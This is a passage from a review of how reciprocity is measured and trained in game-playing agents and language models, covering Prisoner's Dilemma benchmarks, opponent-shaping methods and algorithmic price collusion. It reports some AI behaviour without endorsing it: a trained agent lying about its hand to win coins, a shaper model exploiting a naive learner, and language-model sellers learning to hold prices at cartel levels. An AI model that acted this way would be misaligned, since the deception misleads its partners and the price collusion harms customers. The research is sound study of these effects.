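Suppose each of the four possible outcomes of a round has occurred 40 times. In the following round, the agent cooperated 38 times after mutual cooperation, 3 times after only its partner had defected, 36 times after only the agent itself had defected, and 4 times after mutual defection. It cooperated in 92.5 per cent of rounds after its partner had cooperated (74 out of 80). Its forgiveness rate, the share of rounds in which it cooperated after its partner had defected, is 8.75 per cent (7 out of 80).

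To find which known strategy best fits the agent, the experimenter counts how many of the agent's moves each strategy mispredicts. Tit-for-tat mispredicts 13 of the 160 moves, grim trigger 45 and win-stay lose-shift 77, so tit-for-tat fits best. Without the 40 rounds that followed one in which only the agent defected, tit-for-tat and grim trigger would each mispredict 9 of 120 moves, and the experimenter could not distinguish an agent that stops retaliating from one that never does.

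Extortion is harder to identify this way because its definition requires exact probabilities, which an experimenter can only estimate. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this problem.

A planted defection produces the informative rounds on purpose. The partner cooperates throughout, whatever the agent does, except that the experimenter makes it defect in round 5, or in rounds 5 and 6. An agent that had been cooperating until then would respond as follows, with C for cooperation and D for defection:

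| Agent's strategy | Rounds 6, 7, 8 after one planted defection | Rounds 6, 7, 8 after two |
|---|---|---|
| **Always-cooperate** | C, C, C | C, C, C |
| **Tit-for-tat** | D, C, C | D, D, C |
| **Grim trigger** | D, D, D | D, D, D |
| **Win-stay lose-shift** | D, D, D | D, C, C |

After a single planted defection, win-stay lose-shift keeps defecting, as grim trigger does, but because defecting earns it 5 a round from a partner that doesn't retaliate. A second planted defection distinguishes the two strategies. The experimenter also needs matching games without any planted defection, because some agents stop cooperating around round 6 anyway.

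Finally, the experimenter announces the last round and compares the agent's cooperation in that round with the round before. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, cooperating throughout earns 30 points, defecting only in the last round earns 32, and defecting in the last two earns 30, so defecting only in the last round is the best reply. If cooperation drops, the experimenter can test whether the announcement caused it by repeating the game with a random ending and the same expected length.

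### Language models: early results and Affonso's profiles

The first tests of language models gave conflicting impressions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Fontana and colleagues had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round games against opponents that defected at different rates. All three models cooperated at least as much as a typical person. Akata and colleagues, however, found that GPT-4 defected for good after a single defection, even if its partner went back to cooperating. Newer models have long since replaced these, but having a partner defect once and then cooperate is still the right way to test whether an agent keeps retaliating.

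Affonso's comparison of 25 models, introduced earlier, also covers reciprocity. The models came from seven companies and made 826,990 decisions in all. The cooperation and reciprocity figures come from ten of the 38 games, including four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and three public goods games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models faced up to 13 fixed strategies, among them tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift.

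Affonso calculated how often each model cooperated after its partner had cooperated and after its partner had defected. His main text sorts models into strict reciprocators, grudge-holders, unconditional defectors and one "anti-reciprocator", and his supplement adds moderate and weak reciprocators. The table gives examples, in per cent:

| Model | Average cooperation | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Affonso's profile |
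|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | strict reciprocator |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 56.8 | 83.6 | 0.3 | grudge-holder |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | grudge-holder |
| **GPT-4.1** | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | strict reciprocator |
| **GPT-4o Mini** | 50.3 | 67.2 | 18.3 | moderate reciprocator |
| **GPT-5.3** | 23.0 | 34.0 | 1.8 | weak reciprocator |
| **LLaMA 3.3 70B** | 19.9 | 14.3 | 22.2 | anti-reciprocator |
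| **GPT-5 Nano** | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | unconditional defector |

Most of these models clearly differ from GPT-5 Nano, but the line between strict reciprocators and grudge-holders is unclear. Both groups cooperate more than 60 per cent of the time after cooperation. Affonso counts a model as a grudge-holder if it also cooperates less than 3 per cent of the time after a defection, and compares this pattern to grim trigger. But tit-for-tat never cooperates straight after a defection either, so this rule would make it a grudge-holder too. GPT-4.1 also falls under the 3 per cent limit, yet Affonso lists it as a strict reciprocator. To show that the Gemini models hold grudges, he would need to report what they do after a partner defects and then resumes cooperating.

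LLaMA's label may also be unreliable, because its two rates differ by only 8 points and Affonso pooled them over ten games. If LLaMA cooperated more in the games where its partners defected more, the pooled rates could show this pattern even if no single game did.

### Last rounds and new releases

Models with otherwise similar records behaved differently when the last round was announced. GPT-4.1's cooperation fell from 47.1 per cent in round nine to 1.5 per cent in round ten, much like the drop to zero already seen in Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly changed, with Opus going from 55.6 to 56.9 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped from 60.9 to 32.2 per cent. For comparison, Affonso cites human experiments in which cooperation in the last round usually settles between 10 and 20 per cent.

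Opus cooperated with just over half its partners in the last round. Its response rates suggest that it treated this round like any other and cooperated with the partners that had just cooperated, rather than choosing partners at random.

Affonso compares the Gemini pattern to a theory in which a player builds a good reputation to exploit it at the end. The pattern may have a simpler explanation, since cooperating until the last round and then defecting earns the most points against some of Gemini 3 Pro's fixed opponents, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger.

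Last rounds also distort the reciprocity figures. They account for one in nine observations, and Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in them. If its partners cooperated about equally often throughout, it reciprocated cooperation about 87 per cent of the time in earlier rounds, compared with 77.5 per cent when the last round is included. Experimenters should therefore exclude the announced last round when they calculate reciprocity.

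Cooperation also changed between releases, but not in a consistent direction. Although it rose among Google's Flash models and fell among OpenAI's small ones, as described earlier, some other newer models moved the opposite way. Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 35.7 per cent of the time, down from 56.2 for Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time, up from 23.0 for GPT-5.3. Upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would raise defection from about 50 to 94 per cent of moves, a serious change for anyone relying on the older model. Affonso warns that a company making this upgrade would get a model that defects 33 times as often, but that figure is the ratio between the cooperation rates of GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano.

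Affonso attributes the differences between companies mainly to their training methods. However, he observed only finished models, and three of the seven companies had just one model each in the study. To test his explanation, researchers would have to train the same base model in different ways and run the games again. Because the frontier models played each opponent only once per game, Opus's average is uncertain by about 8 points either way. That uncertainty is small compared with the gap between Opus and GPT-5 Nano, but large compared with the gaps between Opus and the other leading Claude models.

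Cooperation is also a poor measure of success in his harshest Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player scores 7 for defecting against a cooperator. Two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 3.5 a round, more than the 3 each would get from steady cooperation.

### Why equal averages can hide opposite policies

An agent's average cooperation rate depends on both what its partners did and how it responds. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 per cent of the time on average, 32 points less than Claude Opus 4.6. But Haiku's partners had defected before half of its decisions, compared with 28 per cent of Opus's. If Opus had faced defection as often as Haiku did and kept its own response rates, it would have averaged about 54 per cent. More than half of the gap therefore reflects differences in their partners' moves. Haiku may have provoked some of those defections, but it also faced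 a different set of opponents.

Two agents can cooperate at similar average rates while responding to their partners in opposite ways. GPT-5.3 cooperated 23.0 per cent of the time and LLaMA 3.3 70B 19.9 per cent. GPT-5.3 was far more likely to cooperate after its partner cooperated than after its partner defected, while LLaMA was slightly less likely to. A partner might therefore get more cooperation from GPT-5.3 by cooperating first, but had no reason to expect this from LLaMA.

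An agent's score and cooperation rate may not show whether it reciprocates. Three agents might each play a partner that chooses every move by coin toss. The first copies the partner's last move, the second does the opposite, and the third tosses its own coin. All three cooperate half the time and average 2.25 points per round, although only the first reciprocates.

### Extortionate and generous partners

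In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) compared how agents treat different kinds of partner. Five small open-weight models played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of four fixed partners. Two partners were extortionate, with extortion factors of 3 and 1.5. The other two were generous. They started by cooperating, and if the agent averaged less than 3 points, they accepted a larger shortfall themselves.

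The first column of the table gives each model's cooperation rate with generous partners minus its rate with extortionate ones. The second gives its cooperation rate after mutual cooperation minus its rate after the partner exploited it. Both are in percentage points.

| Model | Generous minus extortionate | Drop after exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B** | 53 | 93 |
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B** | 33 | 47 |
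| **Gemma 3 12B** | 7 | 14 |
| **Olmo-3-7B-Think** | 2 | 9 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | −12 | −28 |

Jung and colleagues treat a large difference as evidence of healthy reciprocity and describe the low scores of Llama and Gemma as "passive compliance". That judgement is doubtful given these partners' rules. In a long game, an agent that always cooperates averages 1.91 with the stronger extortioner and 3 with either generous partner. An agent that always defects averages 1 with that extortioner and 2.23 with the more generous partner. The models were instructed to maximise their total score, which required cooperating with all four partners until close to the end. An ideal player would therefore have scored near zero in the first column. Qwen's and DeepSeek's games with extortioners tended towards mutual defection, which left both sides with low scores.

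Refusing to give in to an extortioner can make sense if it teaches the extortioner to offer better terms, but these partners couldn't learn. Llama's result is still odd, because Llama cooperated more with the partners that exploited it than with the generous ones, which doesn't maximise points either.

People don't always punish extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments in which people played against extortionate and generous computer programs. When the games were long enough and people knew their partner was a computer, the extortionate programs earned more than the generous ones. Once people had learned how the game worked, they cooperated with both kinds of program at similar rates.

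Qwen's reasoning shows why it sometimes defected even on generous partners. It assumed that the partner would cooperate with some fixed probability *p*, calculated that defection earns 4*p* + 1 in a single round and cooperation only 3*p*, and concluded that it should always defect, ignoring how its own move would affect the partner's next one. Jung and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt saying that the best move for a single round might not produce the highest total. The difference in how Qwen treated its partners rose from 53 to 80 points, largely because it kept cooperating with the generous ones. The added sentence had almost no effect on Llama. They tested it on only these two models, but Qwen's result shows that a low reciprocity score can come from a short-sighted reading of the task, and that adding one sentence to the prompt can correct it.

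### A planted betrayal

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) introduced a betrayal into a game where agents choose quantities instead of choosing to cooperate or defect. Two firms decide how much to produce, and each firm's output lowers what both earn per unit. A firm that produces *x* earns *x* × (15 − total output). Two selfish firms would each produce 5 and earn 25, while two cooperating firms would each produce 3.75 and earn about 28.1.

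By round 5, two agents running on Gemini Pro had both reached an output of 3.75. In round 6, the researchers set one agent's output to 5.625, the most profitable amount against a partner that stays at 3.75. The other agent retaliated by producing 5. When the researchers then cut the first agent's output to 2.5, well below its fair share, the other agent returned to 3.75.

Yao and colleagues interpret the response as tit-for-tat retaliation. If the agent expected its partner to stay at 5.625, its most profitable reply was about 4.69. By producing 5 instead, it would earn only 0.1 points less while its partner would earn 1.8 less, so the response may have been slightly punitive. But 5 is also what two selfish firms would choose, so the agent may simply have given up on cooperation.

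The recovery is even harder to interpret, because the partner made a large concession, whereas tit-for-tat would have returned to cooperation as soon as the partner did. The prompt may also have suggested the whole sequence. The cooperative prompt that Yao and colleagues print for their other game instructs the agent to match a cooperative partner and punish one that exploits it. They don't say how many times they ran the betrayal test.

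A stronger version would leave out that advice and compare three continuations after the same betrayal: the partner keeps overproducing, returns to 3.75, or drops to 2.5. If the agent cooperated again only in the third case, that would show it demands compensation, which can't be inferred from a forgiveness rate or an average payoff.

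## Training agents to reciprocate

Researchers can also train agents and see which learning methods produce reciprocity. The most obvious method, training each agent to raise its own reward, usually produces defection.

### Why independent learners defect

After each batch of games, a naive learner adjusts its strategy in whatever direction would have earned it more, assuming that its partner's strategy stays the same. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) describe this as treating the other agent as a static part of the environment. But the partner is learning too, and what it learns depends on how the first agent behaves.

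Suppose two learners start by cooperating half the time, whatever happened in the previous round. With the standard payoffs, cooperating earns 1.5 points on average and defecting earns 3, so both learn to defect more.

Reciprocity from B could stop this. Suppose B's chance of cooperating were higher by *k* after A cooperated than after A defected. A would still immediately lose 1.5 points by cooperating. In the next round, B's cooperation is worth 3 points to A if A cooperates and 4 if A defects, or 3.5 on average, so A would gain 3.5*k*. A would therefore learn to cooperate once *k* exceeded about 43 percentage points.

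But B has no incentive to start copying A. As long as A's moves don't depend on B's, B gets the most reward by defecting after every outcome. Reciprocating would increase B's reward only later, once A had learned from it, and a naive learner ignores that effect.

Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of naive learners on a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player scored −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. The learners ended up averaging −1.98 a round.

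Later experiments show that naive learners can learn to cooperate with a partner that already reciprocates. When two naive learners train together from scratch, they seldom learn to reciprocate.

### Taking the partner's learning into account

Foerster and colleagues proposed a method called LOLA, after the title of their paper. A LOLA learner looks for the strategy that will do best after the partner's next learning step. It maximises

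V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where V₁ is its expected total reward, θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers that define the two agents' strategies, and Δθ₂ is the change that the partner is about to make to its own. Since Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the learner can raise its reward by changing what the partner learns. This is opponent shaping, a name that researchers use even when the "opponent" is a potential ally.

Two LOLA learners averaged −1.06 a round, close to full cooperation. Each had an 81.0 per cent chance of ending up playing tit-for-tat, compared with 20.8 per cent under naive learning. When a LOLA learner played a naive one, the LOLA learner earned −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. Each agent did better with LOLA, whichever method its partner used.

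LOLA requires the partner's parameters and learning rule, which a real competitor is unlikely to share. Foerster and colleagues also tried estimating the parameters from the partner's behaviour. They tested both versions in the Coin Game, in which two agents collect red and blue coins and each loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour. With the true parameters, agents picked up coins of their own colour about 80 per cent of the time. With estimated parameters, the figure was about 60 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from agents that ignore colour.

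Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, found another weakness in LOLA, which often fell back into unconditional defection when neural networks represented the strategies, even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two networks that behaved identically could also learn different things from the same update, because LOLA measures changes in a network's parameters. Zhao and colleagues measured changes in behaviour instead, and their agents reciprocated more reliably. Whether agents learn to reciprocate can therefore depend on technical choices unrelated to the game.

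### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a simpler way to shape a partner, one that doesn't simulate the partner's learning. The method assumes only that the partner tries to maximise its own reward and tends to choose actions it expects to bring high reward.

The method uses a standard quantity in reinforcement learning, the advantage, which is how much better a move turned out than the agent could expect on average in that situation. Ordinary training makes moves with positive advantages more likely and moves with negative ones less likely. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage in round *t* with

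A₁(t) + β × γ × A₂(t) × [γ × A₁(t − 1) + γ² × A₁(t − 2) + …].

A₁ is the agent's own advantage and A₂ is its partner's. The discount γ, a number below 1, gives older rounds less weight. The sum in square brackets measures how well things have recently gone for the agent, and β sets the weight of the added term. Setting β = 0 gives ordinary training.

Suppose that γ = 0.9, β = 1, and cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +1 for its partner. If the agent's advantage in the previous round was +2, and earlier rounds are ignored, the bracket is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the added term is 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62. The total is −1 + 1.62 = +0.62, so training reinforces cooperation even though the agent's own advantage from it is negative. If the previous advantage was −2, the total is −1 − 1.62 = −2.62, and training discourages cooperation more strongly than it would without the added term.

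The standard payoffs show why this leads towards tit-for-tat. Early in training, when both agents choose almost at random, each averages 2.25 points a round. An agent's advantage in a round is then simply its payoff minus 2.25. Cooperating costs the agent 0.75 relative to that average and gives its partner 1.75. With the same γ and β, and counting only the previous round, the totals are:

| Previous round | Agent's advantage in that round | Total for cooperating now |
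|---|---|---|
| **Only the partner cooperated** | +2.75 | +3.15 |
| **Both cooperated** | +0.75 | +0.31 |
| **Both defected** | −1.25 | −2.52 |
| **Only the agent cooperated** | −2.25 | −3.94 |

Training reinforces cooperation after the partner has cooperated and discourages it after the partner has defected. Tit-for-tat follows the same rule, and the agents Duque and colleagues trained closely resembled it.

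β needs tuning because the added term multiplies two advantages. Making every payoff ten times larger doesn't change the game, but it does change the training, since the ordinary term grows tenfold and the added term a hundredfold.

Duque and colleagues also prove that the added term vanishes when the agents are at an equilibrium. Permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium, so the method can steer learners away from it but does nothing to move a pair that has already settled there.

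Another test used a simulated orchard with seven agents, where apples stop growing back if the agents pick too many. Five copies of the trained agent shared the orchard with two exploiters. On a scale where 0 is a random agent and 1 is a baseline trained to exploit others, the copies scored 1.63 and the best alternative method scored 0.94. The 1.63 comes from the best of ten training runs, so it is a poor guide to how a typical run would score.

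For larger groups, *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version of the formula that multiplies each other agent's advantage by the same record of how the agent being trained has fared, then adds up the results. If one member exploits that agent, the formula therefore discourages moves that help any member, including those that cooperated. Retaliation in groups has the same problem, as described at the start.

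### Language models trained for reward

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models resist the pull towards defection, as they might after absorbing a great deal of human writing about fairness. They trained small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, each against itself and for its own reward, in three ten-round games. One was the Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs and the moves relabelled A and B. Every model began with rewards above the payoff for mutual defection and gradually fell to that level.

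In Trust-and-Split, another of the games, two agents divide ten coins. Each draws a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points and the other values each at 1. Each agent sends a message and then claims coins. If both claim everything, they get five coins each. The best joint policy is to report hands honestly and give all the coins to whoever values them more, which averages 50 points per agent over many rounds. After ordinary training, the agents reported their hands truthfully but then claimed every coin. Honest messages didn't lead to cooperation, just as they hadn't in some of the promise experiments.

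Piche and colleagues then trained Qwen-2.5-7B with Advantage Alignment and paired it with two comparison agents. The "greedy" agent came from ordinary training, and the "generous" agent had learned to maximise the sum of both players' rewards. The table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split:

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Greedy and greedy** | 27.5 | 27.5 |
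| **Generous and generous** | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| **Generous and greedy** | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| **Advantage Alignment and greedy** | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| **Advantage Alignment and generous** | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| **Advantage Alignment and itself** | 41.6 | 41.6 |

Generous agents do best among themselves, but a greedy agent earns even more when paired with a generous one. Against an Advantage Alignment agent, a greedy agent earns 30.0, less than the 41.6 that two Advantage Alignment agents earn together. Advantage Alignment agents also took more than an equal share from generous partners, so the method isn't purely benevolent.

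In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with themselves and with an unconditional cooperator. Against a constant defector they lost only the first round. Prompting the untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked about as well in that game but didn't produce robust cooperation in the two bargaining games, where it is less obvious what counts as a defection.

Piche and colleagues also froze one agent and trained a new agent against it to maximize the new agent's own reward. When the frozen agent was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI run with little reasoning, the new agent learned to cheat. It sometimes claimed to have the winning hand because scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. When the frozen agent had been trained with Advantage Alignment, the new agent learned to cooperate. The new agent's training was ordinary in both cases, so the difference came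 from its partner.

Computing A₂ requires the partner's rewards, so both agents have to train in a system with access to both agents' rewards. One company could do this with its own agents, but two competitors would have to share data that they normally keep secret. After training, the agent needs only what it can observe in the game.

The results also vary between runs. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play. If those two earned 27.5, the other six averaged about 46, so the overall average of 41.6 is not typical of either group. When Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to another model, Olmo3 7B, all three runs broke down and the model's output became malformed. They had not retuned the settings for Olmo3, so the failure may be due to tuning rather than a limit of the method.

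### Training against varied partners

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, got small neural networks to cooperate with one another without sharing rewards or using a special formula. They trained the networks on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which the reward was 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against fixed strategies that remembered only one round and had randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. The learners weren't told which kind of partner they had.

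Weis and colleagues explain this by a chain of effects, and they tested each link separately:

1. They trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to work out what kind of partner it had and to switch to the most profitable reply within the same game.
2. They froze this adaptable agent and trained a new one against it. The newcomer learned extortion, cooperating just enough that the adaptable agent found it worthwhile to cooperate more.
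3. They trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each put pressure on the other to cooperate more, and both moved towards full cooperation.

In the third step, two agents that both extort and adapt will each push the other to cooperate more, because cooperating is the most profitable reply to an extortioner in a long game. The fixed strategies in the mixed population keep the learners adaptable, and therefore open to extortion.

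Two control experiments support the explanation. The learners ended in mutual defection when Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies, and also when they kept the fixed strategies but told each learner at the start whom it was facing. A learner that already knows its partner's type doesn't need to infer it from the partner's moves, so those moves influence it less. Cooperation therefore required both a variety of partners and uncertainty about which one a learner was facing.

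The effect is less stable under some learning methods than others. Weis and colleagues used their own method, based on predicting how a game will continue, and a standard one called A2C. When two A2C extortioners trained together, they moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later collapsed into defection. Weis and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that language models might learn to cooperate in the same way, since they also adapt within a conversation and have seen many kinds of behaviour. Piche and colleagues' language models had both of these traits but still turned greedy when they trained only against themselves.

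Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, used a computer search to find the learning rule itself. The resulting rule adjusts an agent's strategy after each match using only the agent's own experience and payoff table. In a tournament of five games, it ranked first both overall and when playing copies of itself, ahead of methods that can see the partner's strategy or parameters. However, the search did not reward self-interest alone when copies played each other. It credited each copy with the average of both copies' payoffs, which rewards cooperation directly.

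### Shaping a partner in order to exploit it

An agent that can influence what its partner learns can also use that influence against the partner. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) demonstrated this with two copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. One copy, the naive learner, updated its strategy after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, updated only after a series of five games and saw a running count of all the moves so far, so it could learn how its play in one game affected its partner's play in the next.

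Two naive learners playing each other earned 1.00 each a round, the payoff for mutual defection. When a shaper played a naive learner, the shaper earned 3.96 a round, close to the most the game allowed, and the naive learner earned 0.10. The shaper cooperated often at first, then cut back sharply, held a steady level for a while to keep its partner cooperating, and slowly stopped cooperating altogether. Giving a naive learner the running count without the slower updates did not have this effect.

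This is worse for the victim than the extortion described earlier. A player that gives in to an extortioner still earns more than it would from mutual defection, whereas this partner could have earned ten times as much by defecting in every round. One possible reason it kept cooperating is that, once it cooperated almost always, it had little chance to learn that defecting earned more.

The same method helped both sides in a stag hunt. Without a shaper, 90 per cent of runs ended with both agents hunting hare, and the average payoff was 1.30. With a shaper, every run ended with both hunting stag, and each agent earned 3.96. Garcia Segura and colleagues also got mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but only after raising the shaper's payoff for cooperating so far that exploiting the partner was no longer worthwhile. A shaper steers its partner towards whatever the shaper's own rewards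 favour, which is exploitation in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma with a naive partner.

These results all come from one small model choosing between single-word moves. The risk applies to agents that keep learning from their interactions with others. Partners can't retrain an agent whose parameters stay fixed after release, although the agent may still adapt within a conversation.

### When the cooperating agents are sellers

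When the players are sellers in a market, the game's payoffs leave out the customers. Two sellers who both keep prices high are cooperating in the sense used so far, and a seller who undercuts the other is defecting. Customers pay more when the sellers cooperate and less when one defects. Naive learners tend to defect, which is a failure in the Prisoner's Dilemma but protects customers in a market.

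*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites evidence of harm outside the laboratory. In a study of German petrol stations in places with two competitors, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

In the best-known simulation, Calvano and colleagues (2020) had Q-learners set prices in a market with two sellers. Each Q-learner keeps a table of estimates of the long-run profit from each price, given the pair of prices from the previous period. It also tries prices at random, less and less often as training goes on. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), the programs kept prices above the competitive level without communicating, and Calvano and colleagues attributed this to reward and punishment, in which a seller that cut its price risked a price war.

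Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, confirmed the punishment with a version of the planted defection. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compared the rival's next price with its price in the undisturbed original. Q-learners responded with a cut 1.3 times as large as the deviator's, and the deviator lost money. A seller that only maximised its current profit would also have cut its price, but by only 0.29 to 0.44 times as much as the deviator.

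These programs succeed even though they learn independently. Tran and Yu's explanation is that Q-learners try every action, including price wars that a more selective learner would hardly ever start. But Q-learners don't always learn to reciprocate. Duque and colleagues cite an early study in which two Q-learners ended in mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and a 2023 study in which Q-learners that began with optimistic estimates learned win-stay lose-shift.

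### How much depends on the settings

Economists have since argued about how much the pricing result depends on the details of the program. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of the early studies, noted that the extent of collusion varied with the learning parameters. In one experiment, a faster learner exploited a slower one instead of colluding with it. According to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), collusion disappears when Q-learners explore enough, and there is little evidence that sellers widely use Q-learning. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) adds that the programs compete instead of keeping prices high when they meet opponents they didn't train with, which suggests that they had learned to deal with one particular partner.

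*Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) found collusive pricing across a range of learning and exploration rates, provided that the programs gave enough weight to future profits. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, Conjeaud (2023) argues that it isn't enough to show that some settings lead to competition, because sellers choose their programs' settings. In his model, two owners each pick how much their Q-learner explores. In every equilibrium, both earn more than they would under competition, though they tend to choose more exploration than would maximise their joint profit. If this carries over to real markets, the sensitivity of collusion to settings is poor protection for buyers, because the people choosing the settings profit from high prices.

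Researchers disagree partly because they define "collusion" differently. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that some reserve the word for prices that several firms' behaviour jointly sustains, while others use it for any price above the competitive level. The distinction matters because prices can stay high without anyone retaliating. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues paired seven standard learning programs in a market where the cheapest seller takes every customer. Most pairs ended near the competitive price, although some needed millions of periods. But two copies of a program called UCB kept prices 93 per cent of the way from cost to the price ceiling. UCB learns only from its own profits and doesn't look at its rival's price, so it has no rule for punishing a price cut.

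### What language models learn about pricing

Language-model sellers also keep prices high in some experiments. Earlier researchers looked for punishment by checking how one seller's price followed the other's, but prices also move together when each seller is only maximising its current profit. Tran and Yu avoid this problem by forcing a price cut.

They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, as a seller against three kinds of rival: a copy of itself, a program that matched its last price, and a program that kept undercutting it. They then paired each trained seller with its own copy. In the table, a profit of 0 is the competitive level and 1 is what a cartel would earn. The response is the rival's price cut divided by the forced cut. The language model's figures come from one training run of each kind.

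| Seller, paired with its copy | Profit | Response to a price cut | Does undercutting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained against itself** | 0.10 | 0.00 | unclear |
| **Trained against a price-matcher** | 0.96 | 0.00 | yes |
| **Trained against an undercutter** | 0.96 | 1.00 | no |
| **Q-learner** | 0.86 | 1.30 | no |

The model trained against itself learned to charge a fixed markup over cost, whatever its rival did. The model trained against the price-matcher learned not to undercut, and two copies of it then earned cartel profits, although neither would have punished the other for undercutting. The model trained against the undercutter learned to match price cuts, much as tit-for-tat would. These last two models earned identical profits, but a newcomer could undercut the one trained against the price-matcher without retaliation, while the other would match the cut.

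The retaliation is fairly weak. It made a 10 per cent cut unprofitable in only four of nine training runs, and cuts of up to 5 per cent were still profitable. It also disappeared when Tran and Yu rewarded the model only for its immediate profit during training, because matching a cut pays off only through what the rival does later. The model never learned to start the price war that would have stopped the undercutter altogether, because it rarely tried one.

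Tran and Yu tested nine pricing agents without training them, and only GPT-5.2 clearly punished a price cut. Most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one.

Small differences in how a company sets up its pricing agent may matter as much as training. Bichler and colleagues compared two arrangements in the market where the cheapest seller takes every customer. In one, the model saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every period. Two such agents could keep prices well above cost. In the other, the model saw a summary of past results and issued a set of probabilities for the next 25 periods, and prices moved towards the competitive level. The arrangements differ in several ways, so the comparison can't show which difference lowered prices. Bichler and colleagues conclude that a competition authority would have to examine how a company deploys its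 agent, as well as the model and the prompt.

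## Testing reputation: cooperation with agents one has not met

An agent that deals with the same partner many times can judge that partner from experience. In a large market it may meet each partner only once, so it has to rely on how that partner has treated others. Cooperation on this basis is called indirect reciprocity. Tewolde and colleagues got more cooperation from language models with binding contracts and mediators, but reputation can work where nobody can enforce a contract. Experimenters usually study indirect reciprocity with the donation game.

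### The donation game

In each round, the experimenter pairs agents at random and makes one the donor and the other the recipient. The donor can give up, say, 1 point so that the recipient gains 3, or it can refuse, leaving both scores unchanged. The two will not meet again, so the recipient can neither return the help nor retaliate. A donor always saves a point by refusing, but if everyone gives, each agent gains 2 points over one turn in each role, compared with none if everyone refuses.

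Reputation can make giving worthwhile if donors know enough about recipients. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) cites Nowak and Sigmund's (1998) condition that the chance of a donor knowing the recipient's record must exceed the cost of giving divided by the benefit to the recipient.

Suppose donors refuse anyone they know to be a refuser and give to everyone else. Let *q* be the chance that a donor knows the recipient's record. Over one turn in each role, an agent that gives earns 3 − 1 = 2. An agent that always refuses pays nothing, but gets 3 only from donors who don't know its record, so it earns 3 × (1 − *q*). Giving pays better when

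2 > 3 × (1 − *q*), that is, when *q* > 1/3.

A refuser earns 1.5 and does worse than a giver if donors know the record half the time, but earns 2.4 and does better if they know it a fifth of the time. An experimenter can therefore show donors the record in half of the rounds in one condition and a fifth in another, and see whether the agents respond to the difference.

### Judging a refusal by its target

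The simplest record, called an image score, rises when an agent gives and falls when it refuses. If agent A refuses agent B because B has refused everyone, A helps make defection unprofitable, but A's own score falls and the next donor may refuse A. A would have done better to give to B. Vallinder and Hughes describe a further problem, which is that agents that give to everyone do just as well as agents that refuse defectors. The unconditional givers can therefore spread, and once they are common, defectors can exploit them.

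More complex rules also depend on the recipient's reputation. All four rules in the table count giving to a recipient in good standing as good and refusing one as bad, but they differ on recipients in bad standing. The last column comes from *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025), which modelled a population of 100 whose members tend to copy successful strategies. The benefit to the recipient was five times the cost to the giver, 1 per cent of acts and judgements went wrong, and everyone held the same opinion of each agent.

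| Rule | Giving to a bad recipient | Refusing a bad recipient | Share of donors who gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stern judging** | bad | good | 96% |
| **Simple standing** | good | good | 75% |
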